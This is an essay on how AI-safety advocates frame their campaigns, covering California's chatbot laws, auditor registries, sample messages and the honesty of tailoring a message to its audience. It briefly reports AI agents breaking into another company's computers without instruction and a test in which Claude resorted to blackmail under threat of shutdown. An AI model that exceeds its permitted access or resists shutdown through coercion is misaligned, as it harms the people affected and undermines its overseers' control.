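*From Catastrophic to Concrete* illustrates the argument with chatbots and suicide. Stories of teenagers' deaths make the public angry, and legislators look for ways to prevent more of them. They could require companies to test their systems before release, admit independent auditors, accept liability for harm, publish more about their products and protect whistleblowers. Each of these measures could also apply to harms other than suicide. Once a state has auditors who can examine an AI system and officials who can read their reports, it can use them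 to look for other dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, in which separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually became one durable agenda.

Trippenbach and colleagues do not claim that this happens by itself. Legislators could stop at age limits, parental controls or content warnings, which would calm the public without giving the government any new ability to oversee AI. The campaign could also provoke the industry into portraying AI risk as a moral panic. So they want advocates to present each everyday harm as evidence that AI in general needs oversight, and to keep pushing after the first law passes.

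#### California tries twice

California is a fairly good test case. The deaths of teenagers led it to pass a law on companion chatbots in 2025 and a much stronger one in 2026.

The first bill, SB 243, followed the death of Sewell Setzer. In July 2025 it still required regular independent third-party audits, with public summaries of the results, according to a California Assembly analysis. In August the death of Adam Raine made the news, and the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, wrote to every member of the legislature about the need for safeguards. Public anger was probably near its height, yet in early September legislators narrowed the bill and replaced the audits with self-reporting, according to analyses by the California Legislature. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that had supported the bill, withdrew its support in a letter, *SB 243* (2025), because it said the amended version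 would give users "a false sense of protection".

The Assembly passed the weakened bill by 59 votes to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Within hours he vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. The campaign stalled in 2025 much as Trippenbach and colleagues feared. Companies had to remind users that they were talking to a machine and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, but nobody outside the companies would check whether they complied.

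In January 2026 advocates proposed a ballot measure, the *Parents Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), that again called for independent audits. In September Newsom signed SB 1119, which legislators had named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It had passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI, which Raine's parents have sued over his death, publicly supported the law on the day of the signing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

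The table compares the law with the measures the spillover argument predicts, plus incident reporting. It draws on the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Measure | What Adam's Law requires | Use against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | From July 2027, companies must assess and reduce risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. | Small. The assessment covers only harm to children who use the chatbot. |
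| Independent audits | Existing chatbots need a first audit by January 2029 and another every two years. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. | Indirect. Auditors gain paid work and experience. |
| Liability | Families can sue over actual harm, and prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation. | Small. Only harm to children counts. |
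| Transparency | Companies publish a safety policy and a summary of each audit. The attorney general keeps any full report confidential. | Small. The summaries are about child safety. |
| Incident reporting | The public can report incidents to companies and to the attorney general. | None. Companies have no duty to report their own incidents to the state. |

This law goes far beyond an age limit or a warning label, and it restores the audits that legislators removed in 2025. But it is still a child safety law, and it applies to companion chatbots, which National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) describes as systems able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. OpenAI's agents were not companion chatbots, and the company was testing them privately. Even if the law had been fully in force at the time of the Hugging Face attack,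 it would not have required OpenAI to assess the risk, let an auditor in or report the attack.

#### Where the spillover may come from

The audits are the most promising part of the law because of two other bills that Newsom signed the same week. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and SB 813 sets out how outside organizations can assess AI systems. A California Assembly analysis of SB 813 defines a "covered audit" broadly enough to include both checking that a system complies with state law and assessing it against an advanced safety standard. The same kind of auditor could therefore examine both a chatbot's effect on children and a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

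Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section. If AB 1405, the registry law, takes effect on time, the shorter version applies. That version has no rules on who may be an auditor, presumably because AB 1405 supplies them.

CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, led a coalition that objected to SB 1119 partly because too few firms could do the audits. Mandatory child safety audits might solve that problem by giving auditors paying customers. A firm that has learned to get records out of an AI company, and to tell when a company is hiding something, has some of the skills it would need to look for catastrophic risks. But it would not have learned to test whether a model can deceive its operators, and after ten years of checking parental controls, it may have little interest in learning how.

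But it isn't clear that anger about chatbots produced the auditor laws. Senator Jerry McNerney's office traces SB 813, which he wrote, to a recommendation by the governor's expert panel on AI. Anthropic supported both laws, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). So people worried about AI in general may instead have built a system that the child safety law could use.

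The expert route had a weakness, though, because SB 813's assessments are voluntary, whereas Adam's Law makes child safety audits compulsory for large companies. Legislators were willing to impose duties on the industry when parents were angry, but mostly offered it a framework when experts were worried. This gives some support to the claim in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that politicians will not act against powerful interests until the public cares. Two years in one state cannot establish that claim, however, and California's legislature is unusually active on technology.

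A bill can also cover both kinds of harm from the start. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) would require developers of the most advanced models and large chatbot providers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. It would also have the attorney general set up a single system for developers, chatbot providers and the public to report safety incidents. In February 2026 the state senate referred the bill to its group on AI and social media. A bill like this avoids relying on officials to extend a child safety rule to catastrophic risk later, but advocates would have to keep legislators from removing the part about advanced models to get the rest passed, as happened with the audits in SB 243.

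### One measure, several messages

The same politician can propose different remedies when starting from different concerns. After the Hugging Face incident, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory independent testing, federal oversight and required disclosure of security incidents, according to the newsletter MF Strategies. In an interview for Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, he started from voters' fear that AI would ruin their own or their children's economic future, and proposed a plan to keep Americans at work.

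An advocate who has already chosen a measure has to work backwards from it to the reasons for it. The measure in the drafts below is a national law requiring AI companies to tell the government promptly when one of their systems causes serious harm or escapes its operators' control. "(gap)" marks where the reasons stop supporting the law. Nobody has tested these drafts on an audience.

A message that leads with jobs might go like this:

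> Employers are using AI for work that people used to do, and it may be getting harder for young people to start a career. The government has no agreed plan for those who lose out. (gap) Congress should make AI companies report serious incidents.

Layoffs don't count as incidents under this law, so every AI company could obey it while its customers dismissed thousands of people. A listener who supported the law to protect her job would feel cheated. The campaigner could link the law to work with an example: "If a hospital gives part of a nurse's job to AI and the system makes a dangerous mistake, other hospitals need to hear about it." That is a good argument for the law, but it turns the jobs message into a danger message set in a workplace.

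The danger version needs no such repair:

> In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers without being told to. Outside investigators made some of their main findings only after OpenAI gave them fuller data. Congress should make AI companies report incidents like this promptly, so that somebody can find the fault before a more capable system repeats it.

The third sentence, from MINT Research's summary of the investigation, may be the most useful one in the draft. It gives listeners a reason to want a legal duty to report even if they think OpenAI behaved well afterwards. A reporting duty can't help after an extinction, so if the campaigner added that AI could kill everyone, they would also have to explain that small failures may be the only warning of a large one.

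Here is a version that leads with power:

> AI can now do hours of skilled work by itself, and each new generation can do more. Nobody knows what next year's systems will be able to do. (gap) Congress should make AI companies report serious incidents.

These reasons support a different duty, to disclose what a new model can do. They also support building the next model before China does. As before, the fix is to add danger. The sentence "the more a system can do by itself, the more damage it can do when it goes wrong" would connect the message back to the law.

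A combined message in the order that Engagious recommends might be:

> Many of us worry about what AI will do to our jobs, and we are being asked to trust the companies that build it. (gap) In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and nobody had told them to. More capable agents could shut down a hospital. Congress should make AI companies report serious incidents promptly, so that we find out before that happens.

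The gap is narrower than in the jobs version, because distrust connects the two halves. Someone who doubts that a company cares about workers has a reason to want outsiders to know when its products fail. The law still does nothing for the listener's job, and the campaigner should be ready to admit that if asked.

Starting with children removes the gap altogether:

> When a chatbot encourages a child to self-harm, or an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company that built the AI should have to tell the government.

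Here both harms are incidents, so one reporting law could cover both, as the Illinois bill would. Adam's Law does not require reporting for either kind of harm, so a campaigner in California could present a reporting law as the obvious next step. This message would suit parents and grandparents better than a union meeting, where the campaigner might do better to support a separate measure to protect jobs and ask the union to support the reporting law in return.

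## Keeping the message truthful, and what opponents will answer

Suppose an advocate fears extinction most, but the message that tested best for her is about jobs. A union has given her five minutes to argue for a law requiring independent safety tests. She can open with jobs and stay honest, but that depends on what else she says.

### Lying, selecting and staying silent

She lies if she says something she believes to be false, whether about the world ("AI will eliminate three-quarters of all jobs within five years"), the law ("safety tests will protect the members' jobs") or herself ("I got into this because of what AI is doing to workers"). The last lie is tempting because hardly anyone can check it.

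An advocate who really thinks AI may take her listeners' jobs can stress that concern without lying, even if it is not her main one. A doctor does the same when she talks about the price of cigarettes to a smoker who shrugs off cancer. But people who hear five minutes about jobs will assume that the law is about jobs. If they later read an essay of hers on extinction, they might reasonably feel used. She can prevent this by saying, "I worry about your jobs, and I worry even more that nobody will be able to control these systems. This law deals with the second problem."

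It is harder to say what she owes people when her allies make bad arguments. A programmer who quit a job to work on one of AI's catastrophic risks described this problem on the Effective Altruism Forum. The programmer often meets people who also want AI to slow down, but for reasons the programmer finds unconvincing, such as exaggerated claims about its energy and water use, or comparisons of its typical mistakes with human judgement at its best. The programmer thinks the common complaints about employment, scams and cheating at school are reasonable.

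The argument for keeping quiet when an ally's argument seems wrong is that successful movements need people with very different values. The argument for objecting is that a habit of stressing the downsides of anything new has done real damage by blocking housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The programmer remained torn, but decided to keep objecting to arguments that seemed wrong and put more effort into pointing out common ground. One reader replied that there are easier ways to improve decisions than persuading someone who already roughly agrees about what to do.

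The reader is right about a private conversation, but silence is worse when the advocate benefits from the error. If the speaker before her says a data centre will drain the town's wells, and she knows it won't, she should not collect signatures from the people he has just frightened. She could say she thinks the water figures are too high, then explain what does worry her. This would take some discipline after an election in which opponents of data centres won almost every local contest.

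### Should she just say that she fears extinction?

Nate Soares would probably tell an advocate who fears extinction to drop the jobs opening. In mid-2025, shortly before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, he argued that people with that fear should state it plainly and often, and that softening the message fails even as a tactic. A speaker who seems ashamed of a belief teaches listeners to find it shameful. Listeners also become suspicious when a speaker's stated worry does not explain the speaker's urgency. Discussing the milder worry also leaves less time for the real one. Soares's argument was about content rather than tone, so an advocate can still tell a senator politely that he need not agree with her and that they can work together on other things.

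His evidence came mostly from his own dealings with influential people. At one dinner, he urged the guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. Their boldest claim was that future AI might help Iran develop nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI could improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, and that this might begin within three years.

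Soares also described seeking endorsements for the book, which does not soften its claim at all. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is impressive for such an alarming book, but Soares also reported that few of the celebrities they emailed replied, most people working in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. There was also no gentler version to compare it with.

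His other example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Legislators weakened it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it anyway. A friend of Soares who had helped draft the bill thought it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid. He was not surprised that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance discussed AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, since people who expect everyone to die would usually ask for more than an annual report. He conceded that the bill's failure fitted both his explanation and his friend's.

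#### What his readers replied

Some readers thought the bill's history counted against Soares. One wrote that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and that it was hard to name any opponent who would have supported it instead. This reader thought politicians had become more receptive because AI had improved, not because advocates had become braver. Soares replied that he remembered expecting bluntness to make the bill less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he said this memory might be hindsight.

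Another reader agreed that advocates should speak without embarrassment, but did not believe building advanced AI would kill everyone. An advocate with a more moderate view could say just as plainly that the risk is real and society should do much more about it. This seems right, and it makes the advice useful to people less certain than Soares.

A reader raised a related objection about advocates who put the risk at about 25 percent. They may think that many ways of stopping AI would make the world worse, so they cannot honestly say "this should stop" without explaining how. The reader drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who confidently said that the Shah's regime had to end, and then got a different regime from the one they wanted. To be truthful, such advocates would have to include their doubts in the message.

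Readers also warned against saying that a disaster is very unlikely but so terrible that people should act anyway. People have learned to ignore that kind of argument because they hear it from cranks and salesmen. Soares agreed that the argument does damage, and said he thinks the danger is not small.

### The case for starting with the audience's worry

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder, argues that advocates can open with jobs, or preferably with a harm that moves people more, because people who have begun to pay attention can learn. A parent who worries about a chatbot may come to see that its makers cannot make it reliably safe, and then wonder what that means for more powerful systems. The post cites a Seismic Foundation finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, even though advocates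 were talking more about existential risk. The finding does not show that this talk caused the drop, and American polls in 2026 found much more concern.

The same post contains a good example for the other side. ControlAI, a British campaign group, used a three-person team and a message about catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. The founder thinks such work is critical but will not mobilize the public.

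Much of the disagreement is therefore about audiences. Soares's evidence concerns officials and experts who spent an evening on the subject or read a whole book about it. The founder relies on the Social Change Lab trial, in which ordinary British adults read about several harms and extinction came last, so both could be right. There is a little evidence that an undiluted message also works on ordinary people. In Wilson's small pilot study, after reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, 52 percent of people said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk, and 56 percent said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. But people are not very good at reporting how much an article has changed them, and Wilson apparently did not test a softer article.

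Jacob Coxon's blunt warning on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 was a much bigger test. Coxon gave interviews the same day, and the singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take the warning seriously. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Earlier departures had not had this effect. Fortune (2026) mentions Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who left in 2024 amid disputes over safety.

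Bluntness may explain the reaction, but so may the timing. According to a second article in Fortune (2026), the causes included Coxon's confident manner, the Hugging Face attack two months earlier, and growing worry about data centres and jobs. If that is correct, everyday worries had helped to prepare the audience for a warning about extinction. The reaction at least shows that most people won't always ignore such a warning, but it doesn't show how many went on to support a law.

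The advocate can use evidence to decide the order in which she raises her worries, which is a tactical choice, but whether she mentions extinction at all is a question of honesty, because it is her reason for being there.

### Andrew Ng's criticism

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks many opponents of AI fail this test. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026), a letter in the 27 March issue of his newsletter, The Batch, he says he deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects their intellectual honesty. He criticizes organizations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI", politicians who want to alarm voters, and companies that call AI dangerous in order to block free competing products.

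As evidence, Ng cites a large study by "a UK group", which he found through the newsletter AI Panic. By his account, the study found that warnings of extinction had largely failed, that AI-enabled warfare and environmental harm resonated better, and that job loss and harm to children also moved people to act. He told his readers to expect a flood of messages on these themes. Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a listing of the newsletter's issues, gives the study's title as *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* The study is very probably the Social Change Lab trial, since the country, date and main results match. However, Ng mentions harm to children, while the founder's post says the trial did not cover children and AI companions.

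Ng finds AI-enabled warfare alarming and calls any job loss tragic, and he does not say that the tested worries are fake. He objects to one-sided accounts, which he thinks lead to bad laws. His main example is nuclear power. He writes that oil companies spent years encouraging fear of it, and that the world burned more fossil fuel as a result, causing millions of early deaths from air pollution. He recommends asking whether a critic's position is consistent or whether the critic is promoting whatever currently sways people.

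Communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes AI Panic, had made a similar complaint. According to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites, she objected that groups such as the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory tested messages by age, gender and politics. For example, "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

The best reply to Ng is that testing a message does not make it false or its sponsor insincere. People who fear extinction can also worry about jobs, and a test helps them decide which of these concerns to mention first. Social Change Lab also planned to publish its research on AI messages openly, so that critics could read the same results as campaigners. AI's supporters test messages too. In May 2026 the consultancy Teneo published *Persuasion with Precision*, a study of which arguments for AI persuade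 the British public (Teneo, 2026).

This reply does not defend every campaigner. Ng is right about one who thinks complaints about water use are nonsense but repeats them because they poll well. He would also have a point if the advocate never mentioned extinction to the union and he then quoted her essay to its members. If she tells them herself, his criticism does no harm, and he says he would respect her for it. When she tailors messages to different groups, she can ask whether she would mind each group hearing what she told the other. The words "dangerous" and "superintelligent" would pass this test, because she believes both are accurate.

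### How each framing can lose credibility

A campaigner can give an honest message that looks false three years later. The jobs, danger and power framings are each vulnerable to this in a different way.

#### Job losses that do not come

The jobs framing can lose credibility if it relies on a forecast with a date. Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Nearly six in ten people in Britain agree with him, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). If most of those jobs still exist in 2030, the word "could" will not be much of a defence, because people tend to remember such a forecast as a promise. Some forecasts have already expired, including the 2026 forecast Menon and Zhang used in their experiment.

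Campaigners can also go wrong by believing employers' explanations for layoffs. Ng describes "AI washing", in which companies that hired too many people during the pandemic blame AI for layoffs it had nothing to do with. A campaigner who cites such a layoff will look foolish when the real reason comes out.

#### A catastrophe that has not happened yet

Someone who warns of extinction can never benefit from being proved right, and each year without a disaster seems to count against the warning. One reader of Newport's *Dear AI Companies*, which accuses AI companies of "doom trolling", commented that freely available models were now better than the ones people had panicked about in 2024, "and nothing has happened".

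Campaigners who overstate the danger lose credibility quickly, because each year without a catastrophe counts more heavily against a higher claimed risk. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the campaigner is right and that there is no risk at all. If the campaigner said the chance of catastrophe was 2 percent a year, the chance of five years without one would be 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. After five such years, the listener should still give the campaigner a 47 percent chance of being right (0.90 ÷ 1.90). If the campaigner had said 50 percent a year, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would be only 3 percent, and the listener's confidence should also fall to about 3 percent.

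Campaigners should tie the warning to a level of capability rather than a year, because the danger comes from systems much more capable than today's. But a warning without a date can look impossible to disprove, so a careful campaigner should also say what would reassure her, such as companies showing repeatedly that their most capable agents stay within their instructions even when nobody seems to be watching.

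Evidence of danger can also turn out to be weaker than it sounded. In *Why People Don't Trust AI and What to Do About It*, Ng complains about reports that Anthropic's model Claude resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. He writes that researchers had worked hard to produce that behaviour in a test, but many people came away thinking it had happened naturally. Campaigners can still use the story if they begin with "in a test designed to provoke it".

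#### Capability claims that prove inflated

People can check a claim about what AI does today against the AI on their own phones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that Americans who hear that AI will transform their lives often consider their own experience and wonder what the fuss is about. The speaker may still be right, since AI companies use new models weeks before the public sees them. But listeners can't verify that, and they have heard exaggerations before. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, compared the company's chatbot LaMDA to an eight-year-old who happened to know physics. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which criticizes alarm about AI, recalls that this caused much discussion and that people were sceptical.

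A claim about what an AI system can do is safer when it includes the task, who measured the result and how often the system fails. The table gives an example of risky and safer wording for each framing. The accounting test in it is invented.

| Framing | Risky | Safer |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | "Half of entry-level office jobs will be gone by 2030." | "AI can already do parts of many entry-level jobs. Nobody knows how fast employers will cut back, and there is no agreed plan if they do." |
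| Danger | "AI will kill us all within five years." | "Nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than today's. If companies build it before they find out, it could kill us all." |
| Power | "AI can now do an accountant's job." | "In an independent test, this system finished a week's accounting correctly about half the time." |

The safer sentences are longer and may persuade fewer people at the time, but they are worth using for a campaign that expects to ask the same people for support in 2030.

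### What opponents will say

#### AI will bring abundance

Supporters of AI promise that it will make people richer and healthier. This promise works best against the jobs framing, because both are about living standards. Ng put it simply when he wrote in the 8 May issue of The Batch (2026), "There will be no AI jobpocalypse."

The promise has its own weakness, because people doubt that they will share in the gains. IPPR, a British think tank, criticizes the government for pursuing growth through AI without explaining how it would improve most people's lives. A former teacher in Lancashire told a focus group for *UK Compass*, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." The same project asked 2,774 British adults to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six issues, including independent oversight and the use of health data, and they chose safety on all six. Of the arguments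 for AI that Teneo tested, only one measurably changed British opinion.

The argument that AI will bring abundance hardly answers the danger framing, because an advocate can agree that AI may cure diseases and still want somebody to test it first, as regulators do with medicines.

#### China will win

The argument about China works best against the power framing because both start from the claim that AI will be enormously powerful. The argument is also a serious objection to a pause in only one country. It is much weaker against a testing law, especially since most American voters in the Change Research survey preferred stricter rules even at some risk to the country's lead. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully.

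#### This is a moral panic

Opponents who call the warnings a panic are mainly objecting to the danger framing. Weiss-Blatt approvingly quotes a critic who says that predicting extinction by software is an extraordinary claim, and that the people making it know they lack the extraordinary evidence it needs. Critics can also point to an organized effort behind the warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on explaining that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Teaching people to explain a risk isn't dishonest, but a video maker who takes money from a campaign should tell the audience.

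The Hugging Face attack is a better answer to the charge of panic than another list of worried experts. But it does not prove that extinction is likely, and a campaigner who implies that it does will confirm the critics' view. The charge is less effective against the jobs framing, since nobody needs extraordinary evidence to believe that employers replace workers when it saves money.

Some critics on the other side of politics say the fear helps the industry. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and seconds later praised voluntary rules designed by American AI companies. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This is a good reason to pair every warning with a call for a binding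 rule, though it does not show that the warning caused the weakening.

This criticism is especially hard for company executives to answer, because listeners can ask why they are racing to build something they think could kill everyone. Conservatives in the dial tests were already unmoved by the executives' warnings. An advocate with no stake in an AI company can ask the executives that question herself, and she has a simpler answer when asked why she is worried.
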